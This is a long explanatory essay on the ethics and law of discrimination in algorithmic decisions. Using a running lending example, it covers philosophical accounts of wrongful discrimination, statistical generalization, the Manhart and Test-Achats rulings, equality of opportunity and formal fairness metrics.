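The account can't explain every case, because the first injustice had no earlier one to compound. It also doesn't specify whose past discrimination counts. On a strict version, a neutral rule discriminates only if it adds to discrimination by the same organization, so a newly founded bank could never be at fault for using one. A looser version counts discrimination by anyone, which would make the new bank answerable for what employers and schools did decades ago. Some people will find that unfair, while others will think it is what the account should do.

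### More than one kind of wrong

The three leading accounts of why discrimination is wrong appeal to harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes in *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025) that each can explain some typical cases, but that all three explain cases involving neutral rules, unconscious bias and algorithms less well. He calls the prospects of finding a single explanation "bleak".

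Moreau thinks discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, and that this can happen in at least three ways.

One answer is *subordination*, which keeps a social group below others in power, credibility and respect. Moreau points to arrangements that seem neutral because they suit the majority. Builders usually put light switches about four feet above the floor, within easy reach of most adults but not of many people in wheelchairs, who then seem to need special treatment. A loan form that asks for a monthly salary might work the same way, because it suits people with steady jobs and makes someone with irregular wages look like an exception.

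Discrimination can also deny people *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to make decisions about their lives without having to treat a trait such as sexual orientation as a drawback or keep it constantly in mind. In 2012 a bakery in Colorado refused to make a wedding cake for two men, Charlie Craig and David Mullins. Another shop gave them one for free, but in their view this did not undo the wrong. Moreau argues that this was because the refusal had forced them to think about their sexuality, and about other people's assumptions, while they were planning a wedding.

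The third way is to leave people without a *basic good*, something they need in order to be, and to be seen as, full participants in their society. Clean drinking water, which some Indigenous reserves in Canada lack, is a plausible example. Credit might be another in a country where people can hardly buy a home or a car without it.

Moreau holds that any one of these is enough to make discrimination wrongful, though most cases involve more than one. In a comment on Moreau's book, Hellman (2020) describes what unites them as a failure to treat someone as "a person of equal moral status". Critics question whether they are separate. Lacking a basic good seems wrong largely because it lowers a person's standing, and someone is unlikely to think constantly about a trait unless society treats people badly because of it. If so, subordination may explain most of what makes discrimination wrong.

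The secretly sexist manager seems to be a problem for Moreau's account too. The woman he fires never has to think about her sex, soon has a better job, and belongs to a group that is no worse off. Moreau doesn't claim that her list is complete, and this case suggests she may need to add disrespect to it.

### Does it take a mind?

Whether a machine can discriminate depends partly on what it means to disadvantage someone *because of* a trait. Some philosophers take this to mean that the trait was one of the decision-maker's reasons. A manager who fires a woman because of her sex must then have thought of her as a woman and counted this against her. A model has no reasons in this sense, so on this view it can't discriminate on its own.

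That definition is awkward even for people, because a manager with an unconscious bias may sincerely reject sexism and still react badly to women, without treating an applicant's sex as a reason. To include such cases, other philosophers take "because of" to mean that the trait explains the disadvantage, whether or not anyone was aware of it. The chain of causes may run through somebody's mind, but Moreau argues that it can also run directly from a policy to the people it disadvantages. This reading can cover machines as well as people, and it can cover *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, as well as *direct discrimination*, which treats people worse on the basis of the protected trait itself.

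Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of direct discrimination, as Holroyd quotes it, says that someone treats a person worse "because (X believes that) Y has P", where X is the discriminator, Y the victim and P membership of a socially salient group. The brackets suggest that the cause could be either X's belief that Y belongs to the group or the fact that Y does. The definition still requires a discriminator, but a bank could be one.

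The usual test for a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. If the lender refuses an applicant from B, we ask whether it would have refused her if she had been from A. Sangiuliano reports an objection by the philosopher Lily Hu that applies here. If we imagine her in A with the same income, address and credit history, a model that doesn't use group membership will give her the same score and refuse her again. If we imagine that growing up in A would have given her a different school, street and salary, her chance of approval might have been closer to 70% than to 30%. We have to decide which of these differences are part of belonging to B before the test can tell us whether she was refused because she belongs to B.

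Eidelson has another objection to defining discrimination without considering the discriminator's mental state. If unequal effects are enough, a government that fails to increase funding for middle schools discriminates whenever this harms poorer groups most. He thinks this makes the term much too broad and denies hatred and contempt the central place they should have.

One objection to the idea that attitudes help make discrimination wrong is that motives don't normally affect whether an act is permissible. Someone who saves a drowning man for the reward, for example, does the right thing for a poor reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds this general view of motives but makes an exception for discrimination. Alexander, who doesn't, wrote in 2015 that Scanlon's general view undermines accounts based on disrespect, including the kind he himself had once defended.

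Machines also produce cases that are hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. In a world where every woman is shorter than 5′10″ and every man is taller, a rule against employees under 5′10″ would exclude every woman and no men without mentioning sex. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that such a perfect proxy belongs in a category of its own. A model with enough data about people's habits could end up using a nearly perfect proxy without anyone having planned it.

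People can still be responsible for what a machine does. Moreau has compared indirect discrimination to negligence, in which someone does harm by failing to take proper care. A lender that never checks how its model affects people in B may be treating their interests as less important than its own convenience. That lack of interest is a fault in the people at the lender, even though the model has no attitude toward people in B.

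### What else would have to be true of the lender

Under any of these accounts, approval rates of 70% and 30% alone don't show whether the lender has wronged anyone. The table lists what else a critic would have to show.

| Where the wrong lies | What else would have to be true | Does someone's attitude matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant traits | The score depends on something that doesn't help to predict repayment, like the landline, and this costs people in B loans | No |
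| Lack of control | The score depends on facts that applicants couldn't have changed, such as where they grew up | No |
| Prejudice (Alexander) | Someone chose the features, target or threshold because they think people in B have less moral worth | Yes |
| Disrespect (Eidelson) | The people responsible gave B's interests too little weight, for instance by skipping a check they would have made for A | Yes |
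| Demeaning treatment (Hellman) | The lender uses membership of B, or something people widely take as a sign of it, in a way that marks people in B as less worthy | No |
| Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Refusals leave people in B worse off than they would otherwise be, and they are already badly off without deserving it | No |
| Compounding injustice (Hellman) | People in B repay less often because of an earlier injustice, and the lender's refusals add to it | No |
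| Failure to treat people as equals (Moreau) | Refusals help to keep B below A in society, force people to plan their lives around being in B, or cut them off from credit they need to take part as equals | No |

On most of these accounts, it also matters whether A and B are socially salient groups. If A were people born on odd dates and B people born on even dates, the disadvantaged group would have little reason to complain about the gap unless other institutions also began sorting people this way.

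An investigator would need different evidence for each row. The lender's files would show whether it used the landline, and its emails might show why it chose postcodes. But to find out why fewer people in B would repay, the investigator would have to study schools, employers and housing, which the lender may know no more about than anyone else. A lender could therefore be compounding an injustice even if it examined its model thoroughly and found no fault.

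Even if refusing the low scorers in B wrongs them, the lender might not have to change its decisions. Moreau argues that a practice can wrong someone without being wrong all things considered, because an urgent need can sometimes justify it. The lender's 1,000 approved loans earn it 300 units. If it also lent to all 700 low scorers in B, it would gain 210 units from those who repaid and lose 2,940 on the defaults, which would put it out of business. The lender may instead owe them something other than a loan, such as paying for the rent records that would show which of them can repay.

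## Is it unfair to judge a person by statistics about other people?

Of the 700 people in B who score 0.3, 210 would have repaid a loan. One of them could accept that most people with her score default and still object that she deserves to be treated as an individual, not refused because of what other people did. This objection does not depend on race or sex, so if it is sound, the 90 people in A who would have repaid can make it too.

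### Coarser and finer generalizations

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied to this complaint in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). His best-known example is the pit bull bans that many American towns passed after a rash of attacks in the 1980s. The Harvard Gazette (2003) reports that owners thought it unjust to stigmatize good-natured dogs for the behavior of "a vicious few" and wanted towns to judge each dog by what it had done.

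But a town that tests each dog is still generalizing, as the philosopher Gary Jason explains in *Book Review of Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Suppose an official shows a dog a doll that looks like a child, and the dog attacks it. To call the dog dangerous, the official has to assume that dogs that attack dolls are more likely to attack children, and that this dog's behavior during the test was typical of it.

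The same is true of people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes an insurer that charges more for bright red sports cars because they have more accidents. A skilled driver who owns one will feel wronged. The insurer could put a device in her car to record how she drives, but the insurer can only interpret the recordings by comparing them with those of other drivers. Her premium would still depend on what other people did, though they would be people who drive like her.

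The lender's rent records work the same way. With them, the lender would wrongly refuse 30 people in B instead of 210, but those 30 could still make the original complaint. A loan officer who interviewed them would also be relying on past borrowers. So the lender has to generalize either way, though it can choose how finely.

Finer generalizations cost money, and Schauer thinks a decision-maker may stop looking for information once it costs more than it is worth. Barocas and colleagues ask whose costs and benefits should count. If the rent records cost 80 units, the lender would lose 20 by buying them, since the extra loans earn only 60. But 180 reliable borrowers would get credit, which might be worth far more than 20 units to them. Applicants may also have the information themselves. Someone could show her rent receipts to a loan officer at almost no cost to the lender, but an online form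 may have no place for them.

Schauer doesn't defend every accurate generalization. According to Jason, Schauer accepts that airport screening would catch more attackers if it took Middle Eastern ethnicity into account, but he opposes doing so. His reasons are that staff would probably give ethnicity too much weight, the burden would fall on young men of Middle Eastern appearance, and the alternative may only require passengers to arrive 30 minutes earlier. Jason asks what Schauer would say if the delay were twelve hours. The question is fair, because the third reason gets weaker as the delay gets longer.

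### What can be saved of the objection

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that the duty to treat people as individuals is a duty of respect, and that people can fulfill it while generalizing, an idea he develops in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020). When a footballer praised the manager Harry Redknapp for treating everyone as an individual, he meant that Redknapp decided about training case by case. Eidelson calls this the "thin" sense of the phrase, because a town that tests every dog treats dogs as individuals in the same way. People, unlike dogs, deserve recognition that they are autonomous, meaning they can shape their own lives through their choices.

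Eidelson argues that anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has used her capacity to choose, and must leave room for her to choose differently in the future. One of his examples is an employer who rejects a job applicant for an old criminal record despite obvious signs that the applicant has turned his life around.

Suppose one of B's low scorers ran up debts at 20 and spent the next five years paying them off. She has a complaint if the lender has this history in its files and ignores it, but not if the lender takes it into account and still refuses her, even if she would have repaid. Eidelson's account also lets the lender use her membership of B, provided that it considers what she has done. He accepts this because he thinks respect can require including facts about a person but never requires leaving out true and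 relevant ones. He adds that social conventions can still make an inference from race insulting. It is harder to tell what counts as "reasonable weight" in a statistical model. If few past borrowers paid off large debts in their twenties, the model may give almost no weight to the fact that she did.

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), the computer scientist Reuben Binns distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in ways relevant to the task get similar results. The strictest form of the objection appeals to individual justice, the much older idea that a judge should assess each case on its own, without relying on generalizations about earlier ones. A model can meet the first requirement but not the second, because it gives everyone with the same features the same output. Binns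 concludes that individual fairness is a form of group fairness with very small groups.

Schauer could reply that no human judge meets the second requirement either. But a person can notice a fact that nobody planned for. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated system that decided who could have a state-funded caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Any human who looked at the case would have seen the mistake. The objection therefore reduces to a demand that people get a chance to add relevant facts and that somebody be able to act on them.

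### Pensions, insurance and a true generalization about women

Sometimes no information more specific than a group average exists. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the Department made them contribute 14.84% more each month than comparable men.

In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required women to contribute more than men to its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. It accepted the statistics but pointed out that many of the women would die sooner than the average man. These women would take home less pay throughout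 their careers and get nothing extra in return. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone it doesn't fit.

The Department objected that with equal contributions, men would subsidize women. The Court replied that lower-risk people subsidize higher-risk people in any group insurance, as when healthy workers subsidize sick ones. It also noted that life expectancy differs by race, and that Congress had barred classifying workers by race just as it had by sex. The subsidy would have been small for each man. If all 12,000 employees earned the same, and each man paid $100 a month and each woman $114.84, an equal contribution raising the same total would be about $102.47. Each man would then pay $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less.

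Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this point, thought the focus on individuals was misplaced. An employer can't refuse women heavy work on the grounds that women are weaker on average, since a woman can show that she is strong enough. But nobody can show in advance how long she will live, so Burger saw nothing wrong with using the best statistics available.

Equal contributions don't treat anyone as an individual either, because they charge each person by the average for a larger group. A man who will die at 66 pays toward the pensions of people who will live to 95. In Schauer's terms, the Court replaced a finer generalization with a coarser one. To justify that, it needed the premise that charges shouldn't be based on sex, which it found in the statute. Schauer accepts a moral version of this premise. As Jason quotes him, generalizing by gender is wrong "even when statistically rational",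 because gender discrimination is wrong.

The ruling had limits. The Court refused to order refunds, fearing they could devastate pension funds, although Justice Marshall would have granted them. It also said an employer could set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree use the money to buy the largest pension available on the open market. Burger found this odd, because insurers on the open market could still use separate tables for men and women. A woman might then pay the same as a man while working but receive less each month in retirement.

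The European Court of Justice considered whether insurers may charge men and women differently in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). A 2004 directive on equal treatment required insurers to charge men and women the same under new contracts from the end of 2007. But Article 5(2) let member states permit "proportionate differences" if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this option for life insurance, and a consumer group and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

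The Council of the European Union defended the option by arguing that men and women may not be in comparable situations, since their risks can differ. The judges replied that whether situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the measure. The purpose of this directive was equal premiums, and it described the option as an exemption from that rule, so it was already based on the premise that men and women were comparable. The Court held that an exemption with no time limit worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

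This reasoning is narrower than the headlines suggested, because it depends on the legislature's failure to follow its own rule consistently. *Injustice by Generalization*, a commentary on the case, also emphasizes the inconsistent drafting. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had offered a broader argument. According to Pinsent Masons's report, *Insurers must not distinguish between men and women, says ECJ advisor*, she thought that statistics about risk couldn't justify different treatment because they don't demonstrate fundamental differences between the sexes. An insurer could answer that it doesn't need a fundamental difference to set an accurate price. Her argument works only if accuracy isn't enough to justify using sex, which is the point in dispute.

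The law firm CMS expected the ruling to have drawbacks for both sexes. Women would pay more for car insurance, because they had been charged less for having fewer accidents, and men would get smaller annuities, because they had been getting more each year for having shorter lives. According to the legal database vLex, the European Commission's guidelines let prices continue to reflect other risk factors, so women may still pay less on average if, for example, they drive fewer miles.

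### When everyone uses the same arbitrary rule

The statistics in those cases were sound, but a rule can also sort people for no good reason. Barocas and colleagues imagine a coach who picks runners by the color of their sneakers. Even if he applies this rule consistently, it is arbitrary because it doesn't help him find fast runners. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman distinguish this kind of arbitrariness from inconsistency, in which the same person might get different answers on different days. Software usually makes decisions more consistent, but it can apply a pointless rule as consistently as a sensible one.

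In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually wrong in itself. American governments must have a rational basis for their rules, but private firms are mostly free to choose badly, and the person they reject can try elsewhere. The moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different ones trained on the same data. One arbitrary rule can then exclude the same people from many opportunities without adequate justification.

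The lender that penalized people for having no landline illustrates the difference. It turned away 200 of the 500 people in B whose files justified a loan, all for this pointless reason. Suppose two other lenders also turn away 200 of the 500, but because of quirks unrelated to landlines or to each other. The chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so about 32 people can't get a loan from any of them. If all three lenders buy the same model, 200 people can't. Each lender still makes as many mistakes as before, so an audit of any one of them would find no change.

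Competition is supposed to correct such mistakes. Another lender could earn 60 units by lending to those 200 people, but it won't discover this if it uses the same model as everyone else. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

Their argument doesn't condemn every rule that institutions share. If all three lenders use rent records, they will all refuse the 500 people in B, only 30 of whom would repay. Those 30 may suffer just as much as the people without landlines, but the lenders can give them a relevant reason. Someone who thinks nobody should lose all access to credit would need a different argument, perhaps Moreau's about basic goods.

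### When prediction needs a justification

Barocas and colleagues argue that an institution should first ask whether to use prediction at all, which they call the question of legitimacy. If people object that the police will use facial analysis to oppress them, making the software equally accurate for every race does not answer their objection.

The chapter's main concern is *predictive optimization*, its term for basing decisions on a model's predictions, as the lender does. A college would be doing the same if it admitted the applicants with the highest predicted grades. According to the chapter, an institution should justify several things about its method when its decisions seriously affect people's lives.

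The outcome a model predicts may not match what an institution wants. A college that selects for predicted grades will favor people who take easy classes and ignore other things it wants, such as students with varied interests. A prediction may also fail to tell an institution what to do. A model might identify children at risk of abuse without indicating which of them would be better off in foster care.

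A model's level of accuracy also needs a justification. The chapter reports that models in use typically have an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, and random guessing gives 0.5. The lender's model has an AUC of about 0.81 but rejects 300 of the 1,200 people who would repay. That may be tolerable for a loan, but a family that loses a child because of a similar error is unlikely to care that no other model would have done better.

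People should also be able to contest a decision or do something to change it, which can be a reason to ignore facts that predict well. Many US states limit how far car insurers can count "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse, against a customer. Such a death can lead to money troubles and so to more claims, but the customer couldn't have prevented it.

The chapter doesn't object to all prediction. A bank that uses a model to spot stolen credit cards has less to justify, since US customers are usually liable for no more than $50 of fraud. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, is more critical. It collects seven objections, including that social outcomes are hard to predict, that training data rarely match the setting in which an institution uses the model, and that an appeals process uses up the savings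 from automation. The researchers examined eight consequential applications, including tools used before trial to predict reoffending, and found that the objections applied to each. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

That seems right for decisions about jail. But an institution that gives up prediction still has to decide somehow, and rules that people write by hand have faults too. Barocas and colleagues cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens when giving out housing assistance. Helping those households seems closer to the purpose of the program, but the authorities rarely explained their choice. Choosing a target to predict would at least have made them state their goal. Lending is also one of the easier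 cases for prediction, because repayment is close to what a lender cares about.

### Giving to everyone, drawing lots and sharing the risk

Institutions can also sort people less, or not at all. A city that gives every schoolchild a free lunch doesn't have to predict who would go hungry, so no child misses out because of a bad prediction. But the city also pays for many lunches that parents could have afforded. Universal provision suits things that do little harm when they go to people who don't need them. Lending to everyone would do more harm. If the lender approved all 2,000 applicants on its present terms, it would earn 1,200 units from those who repaid and lose 4,800 on the rest, and 800 people would end up with debts they couldn't pay.

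A lottery can ration something scarce without ranking people. If the lender gave its 1,000 loans by lot, people in A and B would have the same 50% chance. But on average only 600 of the loans would be repaid, so the lender would lose 1,800 units instead of earning 300. Reliable borrowers would have no better chance than anyone else, and some of them would find that unfair. Lotteries make more sense when applicants have roughly equal claims or when nobody can predict much about them.

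A small lottery might still be useful. If the lender approved 5% of its low scorers at random, it would make 50 extra loans and expect to lose 195 units, nearly two-thirds of its profit. But it would learn something about how well the people it normally refuses repay loans, and a few people whom every lender otherwise rejects would get one.

The remaining option is to accept everyone and share the cost, as the *Manhart* ruling required for pension contributions. To break even on loans to all 2,000 applicants, the lender would have to earn 4 units on each repaid loan instead of 1. But a rival that lent only to people with a score of 0.9 could break even at 0.67 units, so those people would switch to the rival. The lender would then have to earn 14 units from each of the 300 reliable borrowers among the low scorers to cover the other 700, who default. Almost nobody would borrow at that price,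 and the higher interest would cause more defaults.

Economists call this problem adverse selection, and it is why sharing risk works best when people can't easily leave. A man at the Los Angeles Department who disliked subsidizing women's pensions would have had to change jobs to avoid it. The European rule applies to every insurer in the EU, so a woman can't switch companies to get a lower life insurance premium for being a woman, though she can still decide not to buy life insurance.

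## Which differences between people justify different treatment?

Few institutions draw lots or charge everyone the same, so most have to decide which differences between people to act on. A rule against using race or sex excludes two of these differences but leaves open which others an institution may use. People in a lender's low credit band may have lower incomes, shorter credit histories or more old debts. Whether the lender may ignore the causes of these differences depends on what equality of opportunity requires.

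### Three views of equality of opportunity

*Relative notions of fairness* describes three views. The *narrow view* is that an institution should treat people similarly if they are similar at the time of the decision. For example, a bank should give the same answer to two loan applicants who are equally likely to repay, regardless of how they came to be that way.

The *broad view*, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, holds that people of similar ability and ambition should have similar prospects in life, whether their parents are rich or poor. It concerns society as a whole, so it requires governments to fund poor children's schools properly and has little to do with any one college's admissions policy.

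The *middle view* is that society has not done this, and that institutions that make important decisions should bear some of the burden. They should discount differences that come from past injustice or misfortune, and assess people as they would have been with the same chances as others.

A Texas law that fits the middle view guarantees a place at a state-funded university to everyone who graduates in the top 10% of their high school class. In a class of 200, that means the top 20. A student ranked 20th at a poorly funded school with an SAT score of 1150 would be sure of a place, while a student ranked 30th at a well-funded school of the same size with a score of 1350 would not. On the narrow view, this is unfair to the student with the higher score.

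One answer to her is that coming 20th at a poor school is better evidence of ability than coming 30th at a rich one. Universities can check this against students' later results, and if it is true, even the narrow view supports the rule. Another answer, which does conflict with the narrow view, is that students shouldn't lose a place because of the school they went to, even if they get lower grades at first. The rule also has a limitation, because it doesn't help poor students at rich schools.

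Taxpayers pay for the broad view, while the decision-maker pays for the middle view, at least at first. A university might run summer classes for students whose schools taught them less, but a lender has no such option. It could treat a low scorer in B as if employers had never refused to hire her, but she would still have to repay the loan out of her actual income. The middle view is therefore easier to apply where an institution can help make up the difference.

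### When the competition starts

The economist John Roemer traces these disagreements to differing views of "when the competition starts". Nobody chooses their parents or their first school, so it seems unfair to hold the effects against an 18-year-old. Someone applying for a senior job at 50 has had decades to show what she can do, so an employer has a better case for judging her record as it stands. People who agree about both cases can still disagree about a 25-year-old.

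Roemer also proposed a method that separates circumstances, for which we shouldn't hold people accountable, from effort, for which we should. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, gives the social and economic status a person was born into as an example of a circumstance. Roemer sorts people into types with the same circumstances, then compares them by how their effort ranks within their type. A student who studies an hour a night after an evening job may rank near the top of her type for effort, while the same hour might be below average among students who don't need to work. The Texas rule does something similar, with schools as the types and class rank as the measure.

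The method depends on which circumstances we count. If the types reflect only parents' income, we treat every other difference, including a disability or a bad school, as the person's own doing. If we add enough circumstances, each type contains only one person, and there is nobody to compare her with.

### Merit and desert

All three views let people of greater merit do better, but *Relative notions of fairness* defines merit as whatever qualities help an institution reach its goals, which makes it less objective than it sounds. An employer who wants cheap labor could count willingness to accept a low salary as merit and satisfy the narrow view by treating equally desperate applicants alike, though few people would call that equality of opportunity.

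*Desert* is what people have earned by doing what they had good reason to think would count. Suppose two students would be equally useful to an employer, but one worked hard for her grades and the other skipped classes. They have equal merit, but the first deserves the job more. Desert can also explain why an employer shouldn't reject women who may want children. Some of these women will take leave or quit, which costs the employer money, but they have put as much into developing their skills as everyone else.

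Loan applicants can also be equally deserving but differ in merit. Suppose two applicants have paid every bill for ten years, and one works at a factory that is about to close. They have done equally well at everything within their control, but the factory worker is more likely to default. A lender that refuses her judges merit correctly but ignores desert. That may be defensible, because a loan isn't a reward for good conduct and a default would hurt her as well.

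### Measuring how similar two people are

The rule "treat similar people similarly" is empty until someone decides who is similar. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical condition, now the standard definition of individual fairness. Their classifier M gives each person x a set of probabilities, M(x), such as an 80% chance of approval and a 20% chance of refusal. A distance d(x, y) expresses how different two people are for the task, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a very large one. Another distance, D, compares their probabilities. For every pair of people, the classifier must satisfy

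D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

In the simplest version for a yes-or-no decision, D is the gap between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one's chance of getting a loan is 80%, the other's must be between 70% and 90%.

The condition uses probabilities because sharp cut-offs violate it. Two applicants with scores just above and just below 6/7 are almost identical, yet their chances of approval are 1 and 0. The condition limits how differently the lender may treat two people, but it allows the lender to treat very different people alike, so a lender that gave everybody the same chance would always satisfy it. Within the limit, the lender can choose whichever classifier earns it the most.

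Suppose a regulator sets the distance for the lender's 2,000 applicants. Here are three distances it might choose and the most profitable rule each allows.

| How far apart two people are | The lender's best rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if only one of them scores above 6/7, otherwise 0 | Approve everyone who scores 0.9, as now | 70% | 30% | 300 |
| The difference between their scores | Approve 60% of those who score 0.9, by lot | 42% | 18% | 180 |
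| 0 if they have the same rank within their own group, otherwise 1 | Approve the top 30% of each group, breaking ties by lot | 30% | 30% | 180 |

The applicants and their scores are the same in every row, and every rule meets the condition, so the only disagreement is about which distance to use. The first distance expresses the narrow view, and the third is close to Roemer's. But under the third, 400 people in A who score 0.9 lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. To help people in B, the regulator would have to make the lender approve low scorers. If the lender approved the top 70% of each group, it would lose 1,260 units.

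Dwork and colleagues say justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator or a civil rights organization would usually propose it. They also discuss adjusting it for affirmative action. If unequal access to resources has held a group back, we might count its strongest members as similar to the strongest members of other groups, even if their records differ. The condition can therefore express either the narrow or the middle view, but it doesn't help us choose between them.

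### Whether to trust the measurements

Any distance relies on measurements, which may be wrong. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities an institution cares about from what it can observe. A college may care about grit, for example, but see only a score on a questionnaire, so it has to assume something about how the two are related.

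One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measurements show people more or less as they are. If so, a college that treats applicants with similar scores similarly is treating similar people similarly. The opposite assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups have nearly the same spread of the hidden qualities, so any large gap between their scores comes from how they were measured. Fairness then requires giving the groups similar results. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found some SAT verbal questions worked differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

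A selection method that suits one assumption about why groups score differently can fail under another. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another pass a college entrance test. If the groups are equally able and the test is biased, a college that relies on it treats the second group unfairly. If the test is accurate, a college that admits equal shares of both groups will turn away better-prepared applicants for worse-prepared ones. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so the college can't use them to tell whether the test is biased.

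"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim, that institutions should treat groups *as if* they were equal because their differences come from things outside people's control. The mathematics is the same either way, but evidence can refute only the factual claim. The lender's two groups do repay at different rates, but a critic can still argue that the lender should ignore the difference because employers caused it. With police records, the factual claim is more plausible. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, although police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. A model trained on arrests would then overstate that group's risk.

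Both assumptions are extreme, and often a biased measurement exaggerates a real difference. In that case, a college that trusts the scores corrects too little, and one that equalizes results corrects too much.

### Splitting a gap in two

Another approach is to ask how much of a gap has an acceptable explanation. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) calls the total difference in acceptance rates "discrimination", in the neutral sense, and divides it into "explainable" and "bad" discrimination. In the paper's example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university with two programs.

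| | Women who apply | Women accepted | Men who apply | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% |
| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **19%** | **1,000** | **41%** |

The gap is 22 percentage points. Part of it arises because most women apply to medicine, which is harder to get into. To find out how much, the researchers estimate each program's acceptance rate without bias by averaging its rates for women and men, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would accept 24% of women (160 in medicine and 80 in computer science) and 36% of men (40 in medicine and 320 in computer science). The choice of program therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

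A university that accepted the same share of female and male applicants would remove the whole 22-point gap, but it would have to favor women over men within at least one program, which the researchers call reverse discrimination. They cite the University of California, Berkeley, as a real case in which the overall gap was misleading. In 1973 it admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study, but a comparison within departments found a small bias in favor of women.

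The split depends on how we estimate the unbiased acceptance rates. Medicine actually accepted 17% of its applicants and computer science 43%. If we used those rates, the choice of program would explain 15.6 points of the gap and leave only 6.4 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this estimate because bias against women lowers the overall acceptance rate of any program that many women choose, which makes the program look more selective than it is.

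What we accept as an explanation matters more. In American census data, the researchers found that a feature called "relationship" accounted for much of the income gap between women and men. But its values include "wife" and "husband", so it largely records a person's sex. Working hours seem a better explanation, though someone might ask why women work fewer paid hours. The researchers leave the choice of explanatory features to the law or to experts. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) likewise reports a proposal that courts should choose them case by case.

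The lender's approval rates for A and B are 40 points apart, although it decides by score alone. If we accept the score as an explanation, it explains the whole gap. If we reject it because past injustice shaped it, and accept no other explanation, the whole gap is bad discrimination. The calculation is useful once people agree on which differences may count, but it doesn't determine which ones the lender should discount.

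### When ignoring group membership makes things worse

If membership of a group shouldn't affect a decision, the obvious precaution is to hide that membership from whoever decides. Žliobaitė defends a version of this with a "twin test", in which two people who are identical except for their sex should receive the same prediction. She would let developers use data about people's sex to check and correct a model during training, but would not let the finished model use it.

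This compromise can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Suppose developers train the lender's model to approve more people in B, but the model can't use group membership when it scores new applicants. It will then learn to give higher scores for features that are common in B, such as living in certain postcodes. People in A who live in those postcodes will gain, and people in B who live elsewhere may lose.

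Dwork and colleagues describe a case where ignoring group membership leads to the wrong choices. In one group, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance. In the rest of the population, it's the other way round. An organization that looks for talent among everyone with a background in finance will therefore pick the less talented members of the first group. It could even pick equal shares from both groups without noticing its mistake.

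Researchers disagree about whether individual fairness requires ignoring group membership. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that Dwork's condition implicitly leaves group membership out, while *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) interprets the idea behind the condition as recognizing groups in order to correct for them. The condition allows both. If the distance ignores sex, the twins must get the same prediction, but if it includes sex, they may get different ones.

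In a medical example with real data, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk from a US health survey of 18,000 people. Screening usually benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index (BMI) estimated a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate had diabetes. For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, it estimated a risk of 1.9%, when the true figure was 1.3%. Without information on race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they didn't need.

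In this case, using race leads to better decisions for both groups, and screening one patient doesn't prevent another from being screened. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may still be reasons to leave race out. Using it in medicine might encourage people to believe that races are inherently different, or increase some patients' distrust of doctors.

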